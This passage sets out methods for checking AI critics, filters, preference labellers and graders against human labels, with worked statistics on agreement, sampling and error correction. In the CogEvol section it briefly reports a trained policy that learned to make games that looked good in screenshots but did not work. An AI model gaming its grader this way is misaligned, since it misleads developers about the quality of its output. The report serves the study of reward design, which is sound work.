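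A model can agree with human annotators more than they agree with each other, even when their labels are not averaged. For *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three trained annotators each compared 1,994 answers with correct ones and scored them 0, 0.5 or 1. The average kappa between annotators was 0.801. The study then averaged each model's kappas with the three individual annotators. At least five of the 54 models scored above 0.801, the highest at 0.813. Han and colleagues call four models "super-consistent" and leave open whether this reflects better judgment or oversimplified judgment. A model could get such a score by making fewer random errors than a person, or by always applying the most common reading of the instructions.

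Agreement between human annotators depends on how the developer prepared them. Those in *Judge's Verdict* studied model examples and had to reach 80% accuracy in a trial of 350 tasks before starting, so their high agreement partly reflects a convention they had learned. High agreement also does not show that the labels are correct. If all three annotators overlook the same subtle error, they agree perfectly, and a critic that notices the error is marked wrong.

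### When people barely agree

When human agreement is low, a critic can match that level of agreement while learning almost nothing about quality. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tested whether AI systems ask research questions that astronomers later take up. The systems drew on papers published before 2021. A judge then read abstracts of later papers and decided whether they had answered each question, partly addressed it, posed it without resolving it, or did not address it.

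A professional annotation team and a non-expert who had helped build one of the systems both labelled 90 of the questions without knowing which system had produced them. They agreed on little more than 40% of the questions, with a kappa of 0.17. Five models had kappas of 0.17 to 0.26 with the professionals and −0.03 to 0.10 with the non-expert. Two of the models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with each other on 67 of the 90 questions, a kappa of 0.60.

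Every model agreed with the professionals at least as well as another human did, but even the highest kappa between a model and the professionals, 0.26 for the study's original judge, GPT-4.1, is too low to rely on. The two newest models reached only 0.21. Mao concludes that the four categories are the problem, since careful readers could not agree on what counts as a substantial answer. Even on the 31 questions where the professionals were most confident, their kappa with the original judge was only 0.11. The category names also affected the judge's labels. When Mao replaced the names with neutral codes but kept the definitions, the new labels had a kappa of only 0.57 with the old ones.

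One of Mao's checks needed no human labels. Giving the judge papers retrieved for a different question lowered the share of questions it labeled at least partly addressed from 74% to 20%. The judge was therefore responding to the evidence and not only to the topic, although it still gave that label to a fifth of the questions when it should have given it to none. A check like this can expose a bad critic, but it can't show where the line between "answered" and "partly addressed" should be. A policy trained on these labels would learn the judge's placement of that line, which differed from both human annotators' placements.

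HealthBench, a test of health advice that OpenAI released in 2025, is a more favorable case. A grader, GPT-4.1, decides whether each answer meets criteria written by physicians. For 34 widely used criteria, OpenAI also collected physicians' verdicts, then scored the grader and each physician against the other physicians using macro F1, the mean of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The grader did better than the average physician in five of seven areas, so it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. This supports using the grader in place of one more physician on those criteria. However, the check did not cover the criteria that apply to a single conversation, which make up most of HealthBench, and it could not reveal a mistake that most physicians make.

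### Expert taste

Expert judgments of research are harder to use as a reference, because experts may disagree even after careful thought. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, the study compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, because discussion partners could have persuaded each other.

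Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above chance. Afterwards, they agreed 49% of the time. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale and limited how often any proposal could appear. The remaining 92 pairs had an estimated agreement of 77%, though the reference label for each pair is still one researcher's preference.

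The 77% is an unusual measure of human agreement because it often combines one person's score for the first proposal in a pair with another person's score for the second. This was necessary when no other researcher had scored both. On the 50 pairs where someone else had scored both, agreement was 83%. Models scored between about 41% and 60%, with Fable 5 the highest. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, but the gap between 60% and the human estimate is larger than that.

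Part of the gap arose because models and researchers applied different standards. The scoring guide told researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Models saw the guide too, but still weighed this heavily when two proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question right. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 by 17 points.

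Baig and colleagues found that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance here, although both were then among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Labels from a critic that scores near chance would contain almost no information about what the researchers preferred.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion, since people had roughly ten minutes per proposal and models could not search the web. The ten-minute estimate matches the timetable, which gave researchers 90 minutes to score fifteen proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them. The labels therefore record experts' quick preferences, and nobody has checked them against how the research turned out. The filtering also removed most of the pairs on which experts disagree, but a critic used in training would have to label those too.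 On the unfiltered proposals, one expert's preference barely predicts another's, so a developer has no stable reference to check a critic against.

### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon et al., 2025) proposes a more formal way to decide whether a model can replace an annotator. It tests whether the model represents a group of annotators about as well as the group's own members do.

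1. Have at least three people label the same items, and set one of them aside. Call this person A.
2. For each item, compare A's label with the labels of the remaining people, and compare the model's label with the same people's labels.
3. Give the model a point if it matches the remaining people at least as well as A does. Give A a point if A matches them at least as well as the model does. A tie earns both a point.
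4. For each item, subtract the model's point from A's. Let d̄ be the average difference over n items and s its standard deviation, a measure of how much the difference varies.
5. Choose a margin ε, the amount by which the model may fall short and still be worth using because it is cheaper than a person. Then calculate t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n). The model beats A if t is so far below zero that chance is an unlikely explanation.
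6. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

For example, on 100 answers, the model might match the other annotators better than A does 12 times, A might match them better 20 times, and the two might tie 68 times. Counting ties for both, A has 88 points and the model has 80, so d̄ is 0.08, with a standard deviation of about 0.56. With ε = 0.2, the value Calderon and colleagues recommend when the annotators are experts, t is −2.1 and the model beats A. If the counts were the same for the other annotators, the model would pass the whole test. With ε = 0.1, their suggestion for crowd workers, t is −0.4 and the model would fail. Because the outcome can depend on ε, which reflects the cost of labour, a report of a pass should state the value used.

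The test improves on a bare agreement figure because it accounts for sampling error and scores the person and the model against the same reference, which avoids the unfair comparison with an average or a vote. But a pass means only that the model can replace one of these annotators.

If the annotators label at random, a model that also labels at random should pass. With two labels, the model and annotator A agree on half the items, so they tie on those. On half of the remaining items, the other two annotators disagree with each other, which gives another tie. The final quarter splits evenly between the model and A. The average difference is then about zero, well inside the margin, and with 100 items t is about −4. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a later version of the idea, therefore recommends always reporting human agreement beside the result. It also warns that such a test can't detect errors that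 the model shares with the annotators.

A critic can also pass the test without being able to detect a rare label. Suppose three experts agree perfectly on 100 items, of which eight are unacceptable. A critic that accepts everything ties with each expert on 92 items and loses on eight, so d̄ is again 0.08. Here s is only 0.27, because nearly all the differences are zero, and with ε = 0.2 the critic passes easily. Invalid feedback was about as rare in Jain and colleagues' study of student programs, so a critic that could not detect it could plausibly have passed this version of the test. Developers who plan to train on the labels should test acceptable and unacceptable items separately, or weight the rarer kind more heavily.

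The original test also needs the same people to label many of the same items, while large labelling projects usually divide the work among many people. *AltRA-Test* drops that requirement. It compares agreement within an all-human panel to agreement within a panel that includes the model, and checks that adding the model does not lower agreement by more than a set margin. About 100 labelled items are often enough.

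### When several ratings are reasonable

The alternative annotator test assumes that each person would give an item one label, but on some items a careful person would accept more than one. For example, if an answer about chest pain advises seeing a doctor "soon", a rater asked whether it conveys enough urgency could reasonably say yes or no. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They argue that making raters choose one label hides the indeterminacy and can lead developers to pick the wrong judge.

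Suppose 100 people rate that answer. Thirty think only "acceptable" is reasonable, ten think only "unacceptable" is, and sixty think either is. When forced to choose, the sixty split evenly, so "acceptable" wins by 60 votes to 40. Now suppose a critic also rates both labels as reasonable but always picks "unacceptable" when it has to choose. Measured against the majority vote, it is wrong, even though 70 of the 100 people consider its label reasonable and 60 agree with it that either label is. A critic that rates only "acceptable" as reasonable would count as correct, although only 30 people agree with that assessment.

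Guerdan and colleagues propose an alternative in which raters mark every label they consider reasonable, instead of only one. The developer then calculates the share of raters who marked each label, which in this example is 0.9 for "acceptable" and 0.7 for "unacceptable". The critic answers the same question several times in the same format, and the developer compares its shares with the raters' shares, for example by the mean squared difference. A critic with shares of 0.9 and 0.8 would have an error of 0.005, while one that marked only "acceptable" every time would have an error of 0.25. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and 8 commercial models, judges chosen by the usual forced-choice method performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by this one.

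Developers who use this method would have to collect new labels, because most existing datasets contain only forced choices. Some raters may mark several labels to avoid a difficult decision. A training filter must also either keep or discard each item, so the developer has to set a rule, such as discarding any answer that at least 30% of people could reasonably call unacceptable. That rule is an explicit choice about values, while using a majority vote involves a similar choice that nobody discusses.

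Disagreement caused by unclear instructions can look the same as disagreement over an item that has no single right answer. Mao proposes using fewer astronomy categories, defining them by conditions a reader can check, and measuring human agreement again before scoring any judge. That makes sense where a sharper definition would settle the disagreement. Where people would still disagree after reading a perfect definition, as they might about whether a joke is offensive, recording the range of reasonable ratings keeps information that a stricter rule would discard.

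### Why other models are no substitute

Human labels are expensive, so developers may instead check a critic against other models, or against a reference label chosen by a vote among models. This would work well if the models made independent mistakes. If nine independent judges were each right about two thirds of the time, their majority vote would usually be right.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real judges fall short of this. Nine models from seven developers labelled pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was unusually strong, a majority vote of 100 people for each of 1,000 pairs. For every two judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if the judges are always wrong on the same items. The average was 0.391.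 A formula from survey statistics converts this to an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) · φ]

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation. For nine judges the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs. A simulation in which the judges had the same individual error rates but made their mistakes independently predicted about 94%. The best single judge got 71.8%, so adding the other eight raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. On two related datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct answers.

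Some of these shared errors may be differences of interpretation. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people were divided. If 55 people choose one label and 45 another, a judge that agrees with the 45 is counted as wrong. When all nine judges were wrong, about half of their verdicts were "contradiction", although people chose that label for only 16.5% of the pairs. The models seem to share a lower threshold than people for calling something a contradiction. For a developer who wants labels that match people's, this shared threshold is as harmful as a shared mistake, and adding judges does not correct it.

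Newer evidence on a different task gives a similar number. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses models to label products for online shops, used 21 judges, some of them the same model with different instructions. Their errors correlated at 0.36 on average, which makes the 21 judges worth about 2.6 independent votes. Judges from the same model family correlated at 0.53 and judges from different families at 0.34, so switching families reduces shared errors more than rewriting the prompt does. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so a group of models can be a better critic than any one of them and yet be poor evidence that its own labels are right.

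The same correlations can leave errors in the reference labels when models draft them. Developers commonly have several models label each item and ask a person to check only the items on which the models differ. In Kohli's data, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. Under this procedure, nobody would have checked those 29 pairs, and the wrong labels would have become the reference. On the unanimous pairs, a new critic that repeated all 29 mistakes would then score 100%, while one that got every pair right would score 90.9%.

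It is safer to have a person review every drafted label, as Leung and colleagues did in their test of citation judges. But a reviewer who sees a label that six models support may approve it without working through the item, especially after approving hundreds of others. Developers can measure this effect cheaply by having people label a random sample before they see any draft, including items on which all the models agree. The difference between those labels and the reviewed ones shows how much of the reference came from the models.

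## How filters, preference labellers and graders are checked

The right way to compare a critic with good reference labels depends on how the developer uses the critic's output. Most of the items a filter accepts have to be good. A preference labeller has to pick the better of two answers, and a grader has to rank answers to the same prompt correctly. A critic can do one of these jobs well and another badly, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

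### Filters

Developers usually measure a filter by its precision, the share of kept items that people judge acceptable, at several cutoffs. They rank all the items by the critic's score and keep the top 80%, then the top 60% and so on. West and colleagues did this for statements about everyday cause and effect that they had generated with GPT-3. Their critic was RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model better suited to classifying text than writing it. They trained it on 8,000 statements with one human label each and held back another 2,000 for tuning and testing. To measure precision, they had three people rate each of 3,000 statements drawn before any filtering.

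| Statements kept | Share kept | Precision | Acceptable statements kept | Acceptable share of those newly discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million | 100% | 78.5% | 5.1 million | |
| 5.1 million | 79% | 88.4% | 4.5 million | 42% |
| 4.4 million | 68% | 91.5% | 4.0 million | 69% |
| 3.0 million | 46% | 95.3% | 2.9 million | 83% |
| 2.5 million | 38% | 96.4% | 2.4 million | 90% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published sizes and precision figures, and are approximate because the sizes are rounded. Precision rises with each stricter setting, while the number of acceptable statements falls by more than half from the top of the table to the bottom. At the strictest setting, the critic discards 4 million statements, about two thirds of which people would have accepted. The first cut removes more unacceptable statements than acceptable ones. The last cut still raises precision,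 although it removes about nine acceptable statements for every unacceptable one.

Precision does not measure how much good data a filter discards. Two filters can both reach 96% precision when one keeps half of the good data and the other keeps a tenth. A developer can calculate sensitivity, the share of good data kept, by multiplying precision by the share of all data kept and dividing by the base rate of good data. For the strictest setting, that is 0.964 × 0.38 / 0.785, or 47%.

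Losing good data did little visible harm in this case. Raters accepted 82.9% of the output from a model trained on the 4.4 million statements, a rate between those for no filtering and the strictest filtering. The kept statements were also more varied in wording. After West and colleagues removed near-duplicates, 80% of the most heavily filtered set remained, compared with about 68% of the full set. But variety in wording doesn't show whether the filter kept the same range of subjects. A filter could remove most statements about an uncommon subject without lowering the acceptance rate or the share left after removing near-duplicates. Detecting this would require human labels for rejected statements, sorted by subject.

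West and colleagues also tested what their critic relied on by hiding parts of each statement. They used average precision, which summarises precision across all possible cut-offs. Random scores got 79.3 and the full critic got 94.0. A critic given only the first half of each statement, the event, got 86.2, nearly half of the full critic's gain over random scores. It could reject an odd event, such as a person having a fire in the bath, but it couldn't detect that someone who cannot find his shirt is unlikely to be wearing it as a result.

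When the filter keeps few statements, its measured precision is also based on few labels. In a smaller comparison with 300 test statements, precision for GPT-3's statements was 91.7% with 40% kept, 90.0% with 30% kept and 98.3% with 20% kept, which is only 60 statements.

*Localized Symbolic Knowledge Distillation for Visual Commonsense Models* (Park, Hessel and colleagues, 2023) extended this work to images, where the task was harder and the critic weaker. It generated training data about particular regions of photographs, such as what one person in a group is doing. ChatGPT wrote questions, answers and reasons using only text descriptions of each picture, so a mistaken description could lead to a false statement. The critic, built on a model called BLIP-2, was given the pictures themselves. It was trained on 20,000 labelled statements, with 4,000 more for evaluation. Two annotators checked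 whether each answer was visually correct and whether the reason supported it. One rejection on either point made a statement unacceptable, and only 45% of the statements passed.

Keeping the 20% of statements with the highest scores raised acceptance from 45% to 70%. Out of every 100 statements, the filter keeps 14 acceptable ones and 6 unacceptable ones, so 30% of the resulting training data is still bad. It also discards 31 of the 45 acceptable statements. Park and colleagues report an overall precision of 66.8% and a recall of 65.7% for the critic, but those figures can't describe the filter as they used it, because keeping only 20% of statements gives a recall of about 31%.

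### Preference labellers

The natural measure for a preference labeller is pairwise agreement, the share of pairs on which it picks the answer people preferred. Raw agreement works better here than for a filter because the order of the two answers is arbitrary. Neither label is rare, so a labeller that always chose the first answer would score about 50%. The figure still depends on which pairs the developer includes, because a large difference in quality is easier to spot than a small one.

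*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a 2023 Google study, measured how often PaLM 2 Large, then one of the company's main models, agreed with human preference labels. With the best prompts, the model matched the human label on 78.0% of pairs of Reddit summaries, 69.1% of pairs of chatbot replies compared for helpfulness and 72.1% of those compared for harmlessness. The study compares the 78.0% with an estimate that people agree with one another on 73–77% of summary pairs. The model was tested only on summary pairs where the human labeller had been confident, so the comparison favors the model if the estimate includes pairs on which people were unsure.

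The researchers showed the model each pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the two results. Without this step, many labels would have depended on the order. PaLM 2 Large chose the same position both times in 18% of pairs, and the smallest version did so in 56%.

The reward model trained on the labeller's output also needs checking, because the policy learns from it. The study compared reward models trained on AI labels with ones trained on human labels, testing both on human preferences that neither had seen. Those trained on human labels were more accurate on every task, scoring 79.3% against 74.2% for summaries, 76.0% against 67.8% for helpfulness and 72.1% against 69.7% for harmlessness. But people had no clear preference between the resulting policies on summaries or helpfulness, and they judged 88% of replies harmless from the policy trained with AI labels, against 76% from the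 one trained with human labels. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the test preferences came from the same source as the human training labels, so a reward model could gain accuracy by learning those labellers' habits.

The same study compared two prompts for labelling summaries. The short one asked only which summary was better. The detailed one defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and had the model reason before answering.

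| | Short prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller's agreement with people | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Accuracy of the reward model trained on its labels | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| How often people preferred the resulting policy's summaries | 41% | 59% |

The reward models' accuracies were in the reverse order of the results after training, while the labellers' own agreement was in the same order. A developer who chose between the two set-ups by reward-model accuracy would have picked the one that produced the worse policy. (A reward model can score higher than the labeller that taught it because the study tested them on different pairs.)

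This is one comparison between two training runs, and part of the 59% reflects a preference for longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowers it to 55%. Another result from the study suggests that large differences in agreement can also have little effect on training results. The smallest PaLM 2 model matched people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, but people still preferred the policy trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on the large model's labels. After adjusting for length, both figures were 59%. Larger experiments are needed to determine whether accuracy predicts training results in general.

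Shared benchmarks let developers compare reward models on the same prompts. RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in 2025, gives the model one good answer and three bad ones for most of its prompts. The model gets credit only if it scores the good answer highest, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. This format is closer to rejection sampling than a pairwise test, and it is also harder. A reward model that scored the good answer above any single bad one 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, would score it above all three only 73% of the time.

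The prompts in RewardBench 2 cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, math, safety and staying on the subject. Each prompt in a separate set has several equally good answers, which a model should score close together and above the bad ones. When the benchmark came out, models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench, and the best scored below 80%. Programs and other models supplied many of the reference labels, so a score only partly measures agreement with people.

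### Step labellers and rubric graders

Some critics label each step of a solution instead of the whole. Math-Shepherd (Wang and colleagues, late 2023) labels steps in math solutions without human annotators. A model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step counts as good if at least one continuation reaches the known correct answer. A reward model then learns from these labels. To check the labels, the researchers labelled 160 steps by hand. With four continuations per step, the automatic labels matched the human ones 86% of the time.

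The automatic label records whether the model can still reach the right answer after a step, which is not quite the same as whether the step is sound. Suppose a model recovers from a certain wrong step in one attempt out of five. The chance of at least one success is then 59% with four attempts and 97% with sixteen. A single success makes the wrong step a false positive, so running more attempts can make this kind of label worse. An overall accuracy of 86% doesn't show how often this happens, so it would be more useful to measure agreement on only the steps that people marked as wrong.

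*CogEvol* (2026) reports a check on a more elaborate grader. The company of the same name, working with Tsinghua University, trained models to produce slides and interactive web pages for lessons. The reward for a web page combines two judges' scores for its appearance and content, checks of how it displays on smaller screens, and the results of a program that operates its controls in a real browser. Pages that fail the browser test badly enough get a reward of zero.

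A human rater scored 128 pages from 0 to 5 without seeing the rewards. Two models of different sizes had each produced eight pages for each of eight prompts. The Spearman correlation between rewards and ratings was 0.749. The team had used the same measure to choose among versions of the judges' instructions, so the correlation on new pages may be somewhat lower.

The reward averaged 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, much higher than the rater's average of 0.25. This does little harm in *CogEvol*'s training, which generates eight pages for each prompt and rewards each page relative to the others, so only the order within each group matters. The published correlation pools all 128 pages, so it also reflects differences between prompts and between the two models. A reward that could only distinguish the large model's pages from the small model's would correlate with the ratings across the whole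 sample but be useless for ranking pages within a group. The average correlation within the sample's sixteen groups of eight would have been a better measure of how well the reward ranks pages for training.

The correlation with human ratings also barely reflected the browser test, the part of the reward that mattered most in training. The two judges alone reached 0.741, and adding the screen-size checks, the browser test and the rule for failed pages raised this by 0.008. Pearson correlation fell from 0.715 to 0.675, so a developer who chose the reward by that measure would have left the browser test out. Yet when the team trained a model with an earlier reward that lacked the browser test, the model learned to make games that looked good in screenshots but did not work. Its games scored 18.8 on the final reward's 100-point scale, against 57.6 for the model trained with the browser test.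 That scale favors the second model, which trained on it, but a small round of hand testing also showed an improvement, with 6 of 24 pages unusable before the change and 3 of 30 after it.

Most of that fall in Pearson correlation comes from a disagreement that the team wanted. Eighteen of the rated pages got a reward of zero, and the rater gave 13 of them some credit, usually very little, for what was on the screen. Partial credit is reasonable when judging a finished page, but in training it would reward the policy for producing pages that do not respond. There can therefore be good reasons for a reward to differ from the human rating.

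In one check that needed no human labels, the team measured how often a judge gave the top score for scientific correctness. Under the earlier instructions, 91% of one model's pages got that score. If all eight pages in a group get the same score, the policy learns nothing from it. Revised instructions that described what each score means reduced the share to 3%, and agreement with the rater also rose.

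### Which label people should check

Many critics reach a label through several smaller decisions, so a developer has to choose whether human raters should check those decisions or the final label. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) faced this choice in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, which tests a way to make a model describe behavior it picked up in training. One judge decided whether a description was right. If it was wrong, another judge picked out its main claim and graded how close that claim came to the truth. Kutsyk and Zieliński reasoned that most of the smaller decisions could be correct but combined incorrectly, so they had raters check the final labels. Their judges were used only for evaluation, but a critic used in training raises the same problem.

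They did not measure how often this happens, but arithmetic shows how it could. Suppose a critic checks answers against 20 rules and rejects any answer that seems to break one. If it wrongly finds a violation in 2% of its checks on rules that an answer obeys, and these mistakes are independent, it rejects 33% of the answers that break no rule. A developer could still accurately report 98% agreement on single rules.

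Four people and two language models rated the final labels in Kutsyk and Zieliński's study. The main judge had a kappa of 0.53 with the raters' majority, and only 64% of the descriptions it accepted were also accepted by most of the human raters. A third judge, which separated broad descriptions from narrow ones, had a kappa of 0.15. In one test the judges had counted 420 of 500 descriptions as both correct and broad, but judging by the raters' verdicts, the true number was between 110 and 150. Correcting the main judge's errors left the order of the two methods unchanged in six of seven tests. Labels of this quality may be good enough to compare two methods, but if the main judge were used as a training filter, many of the examples it accepted would be bad.

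A critic's verdict on one rule can also change when it checks many rules at once. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 500 conversations, using 57 rules adapted from the ones OpenAI publishes for its models. Each judge checked the rules one at a time in separate requests, and then all together. In one conversation, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the assistant replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but found none when given all 57 rules.

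A conversation that breaks any rule breaks the whole set, so a judge should reach the same verdict whether it checks the rules separately or together. With two rules, the two methods conflicted on roughly 10–30% of conversations, depending on the judge, and with all 57 they conflicted on 40–80%. Accumulated false alarms could explain some of this increase, since 57 separate checks with a 2% false-alarm rate each would flag 68% of conversations that break no rule. But false alarms can't easily explain why the judges' verdicts on individual rules also changed. For 65–79% of the rules, depending on the judge, the rate of violations found when the other rules were present differed by more than chance would explain, and it was almost always lower. The judges nearly always combined their verdicts correctly, in that their decision on the whole set followed from the rule-by-rule verdicts they gave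 in the same response.

Liao and colleagues compared each judge with itself, not with people, so their results do not show which verdict is right. Leniency may be reasonable when an answer breaks a rule about being concise in order to follow another about being thorough. The judges also became more lenient about a rule on preventing imminent real-world harm, which is more worrying.

The attempted remedies have the same limitation. Requiring the judges to give a verdict on every rule before an overall verdict reduced conflicts for three judges and increased them for two. Training one judge, Gemma-4-31B, to match its own separate verdicts cut conflicts from 71% to 38% of new conversations, but it would also have taught the judge to repeat any mistakes in those verdicts.

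A critic that agrees with human labels when tested on one rule at a time may agree less often when it is given the full rule set during training. It is safer to test the critic with the same prompt and rules it will have during training, and to compare its final label with human judgments of the whole answer. Human labels for single rules are still worth collecting for a smaller sample, because they help locate the source of a wrong final label.

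## How many human labels are needed and how known error is corrected

Every measure of a critic's accuracy comes from a limited number of items that people have labelled, and a different sample would give somewhat different figures. Suppose people label 100 random answers from the running example, and the critic matches them on 86. Statisticians express the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. For a share p̂ of n items, a good choice is the Wilson interval,

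[p̂ + z²/2n ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For 86 out of 100 it runs from about 78% to 91%. Labelling four times as many items would roughly halve its width.

The interval for sensitivity is wider because only the acceptable answers count towards it. If the sample contains 20 of these and the critic accepts 18, its sensitivity lies between about 70% and 97%. (The simpler textbook formula, which leaves out the z² terms, gives an impossible upper limit of 103%.) Specificity, from 68 of 80 unacceptable answers, lies between about 76% and 91%. Estimating sensitivity to within five percentage points takes about 140 acceptable answers. A developer would have to label about 700 random answers to find that many at a base rate of 20%, and about 7,000 at 2%.

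### Sampling rare labels

A critic can look accurate on a random sample that contains almost none of the faulty items it is meant to find. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested models as checkers of BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. Faulty pairs made up 5.5% of the benchmark, so a checker that never reported a fault would have matched the majority of human judges on 94.5% of pairs. The models matched the majority on 93.7–95.3% of pairs but found only 9–20% of the faulty ones. A single human judge matched the majority on only 86.9% of pairs but found 47% of the faulty ones.

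A random sample of 100 pairs would contain five or six faulty ones. If a model found one of six, the Wilson interval for the share of faulty pairs it can find would run from 3% to 56%, too wide to show even that the model is worse than the human judge.

Developers therefore need to add rare items deliberately. They can't select items by human label before people have labelled them, but they can plant known errors, as Leung and colleagues did in their citation test, although planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. They can also have people label equal numbers of the items that the critic accepted and rejected. This is easy to do, but the results need reweighting. In the running example, such a sample might look like this:

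| | People would accept | People would reject | Answers that each one represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 answers the critic accepted | 210 | 140 | 3,000 / 350 = 8.6 |
| 350 answers the critic rejected | 10 | 340 | 7,000 / 350 = 20 |

The raw counts give a sensitivity of 210/220, or 95%, and a specificity of 340/480, or 71%. Both are wrong because accepted answers make up a larger share of the sample than of the full set. Multiplying each count by the number of answers that each labeled answer represents restores the original counts of 1,800, 1,200, 200 and 6,800, which give the true sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 85%. Precision needs no reweighting, since 210 of the 350 accepted answers is already 60%. A developer who only wants to know a filter's precision needs labels only for accepted answers.

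Reweighting can also show how little information a sample provides about rare errors. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) checked whether YouTube videos supported the claims for which an AI search system cited them. To validate their judges, they drew samples split evenly between claims that one judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had called supported and claims it had called unsupported. In one sample of 101 claims, a person judged 46 unsupported. Gemini had called all 46 unsupported, along with 5 of the 55 that the person judged supported.

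These counts suggest a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 91%. In the full data, however, Gemini rejected only 3.8–6.0% of claims, depending on the subject. If the overall rejection rate is 5%, reweighting raises sensitivity to 99.5%, because false alarms are much rarer in the full data than in the balanced sample. Specificity stays at 100% but becomes very uncertain. The person found no unsupported claims among the 50 that Gemini accepted, but the true rate of unsupported claims among accepted ones could be as high as 7%. Since accepted claims make up 95% of the data, Gemini could be rejecting as few as 40% of the unsupported claims. A single unsupported claim among those 50 would have lowered the specificity estimate from 100% to 70%.

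### Items that share a prompt or helped to tune the critic

The Wilson formula assumes that items are independent, but answers to the same prompt usually are not, because a critic that misunderstands the prompt may misjudge all of them. The formula for the effective number of votes from correlated judges also applies here. If the critic's errors on the same prompt correlate at 0.3, ten answers to one prompt give about as much information as 2.7 independent ones. A sample of 100 labels from ten such prompts is equivalent to about 27 independent labels, and the interval around 86% widens to 68–95%. Labelling one answer to each of 100 prompts avoids this correlation.

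A developer who needs several answers per prompt can use the bootstrap, which recalculates a figure on many random resamples of the data to see how much it varies. Each resample must draw whole prompts, with all their answers, instead of single answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, likewise keeps two models' answers to each question together when comparing the models.

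Items that a developer used to improve the critic's prompt can't also be used to measure its accuracy. Suppose 20 versions of the prompt are all 80% accurate and make independent mistakes. On 100 items, the best version will score about 87% on average, by luck. A confidence interval around 87% does not account for having picked the best of 20 scores.

The usual remedy is to set some labelled items aside until the prompt is final, which leaves fewer for tuning. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic, 2023) describes an alternative for models trained on the labels. The method splits the labelled items into parts, trains on all but one part, measures errors on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. It gave consistently more precise results than reserving a fraction of the labels for training. Rotating the parts this way works for automatic tuning, but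 not when a person rewrites the instructions after reading every mistake, because that person has already seen all the items.

### Correcting the pass rate

Once a developer knows a critic's error rates, simple algebra can remove their effect on an average. Let b be the base rate and a the share of answers that the critic accepts. Collot and colleagues' formula for a judge's pass rate simplifies to

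a = J · b + 1 − specificity

where J is the Youden index. Solving for b gives

b = (a + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The critic in the running example accepts 30% of answers, so the estimate is (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.75 = 20%, which matches the true base rate.

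The correction divides by J, so a weak critic magnifies any error in the other numbers. A one-point error in the pass rate changes the corrected base rate by 1.3 points when J is 0.75 and by five points when J is 0.2. The critic's error rates are also estimates. If the developer had used a specificity of 0.76, the bottom of its interval, the corrected base rate would have been 9%. With a specificity of 0.91, it would have been 26%.

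Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include this uncertainty. Suppose the critic labels n answers and the calibration set has m₁ acceptable and m₀ unacceptable ones. The variance of the corrected estimate, which is the square of its typical error, is then approximately

[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − b)² · specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + b² · sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

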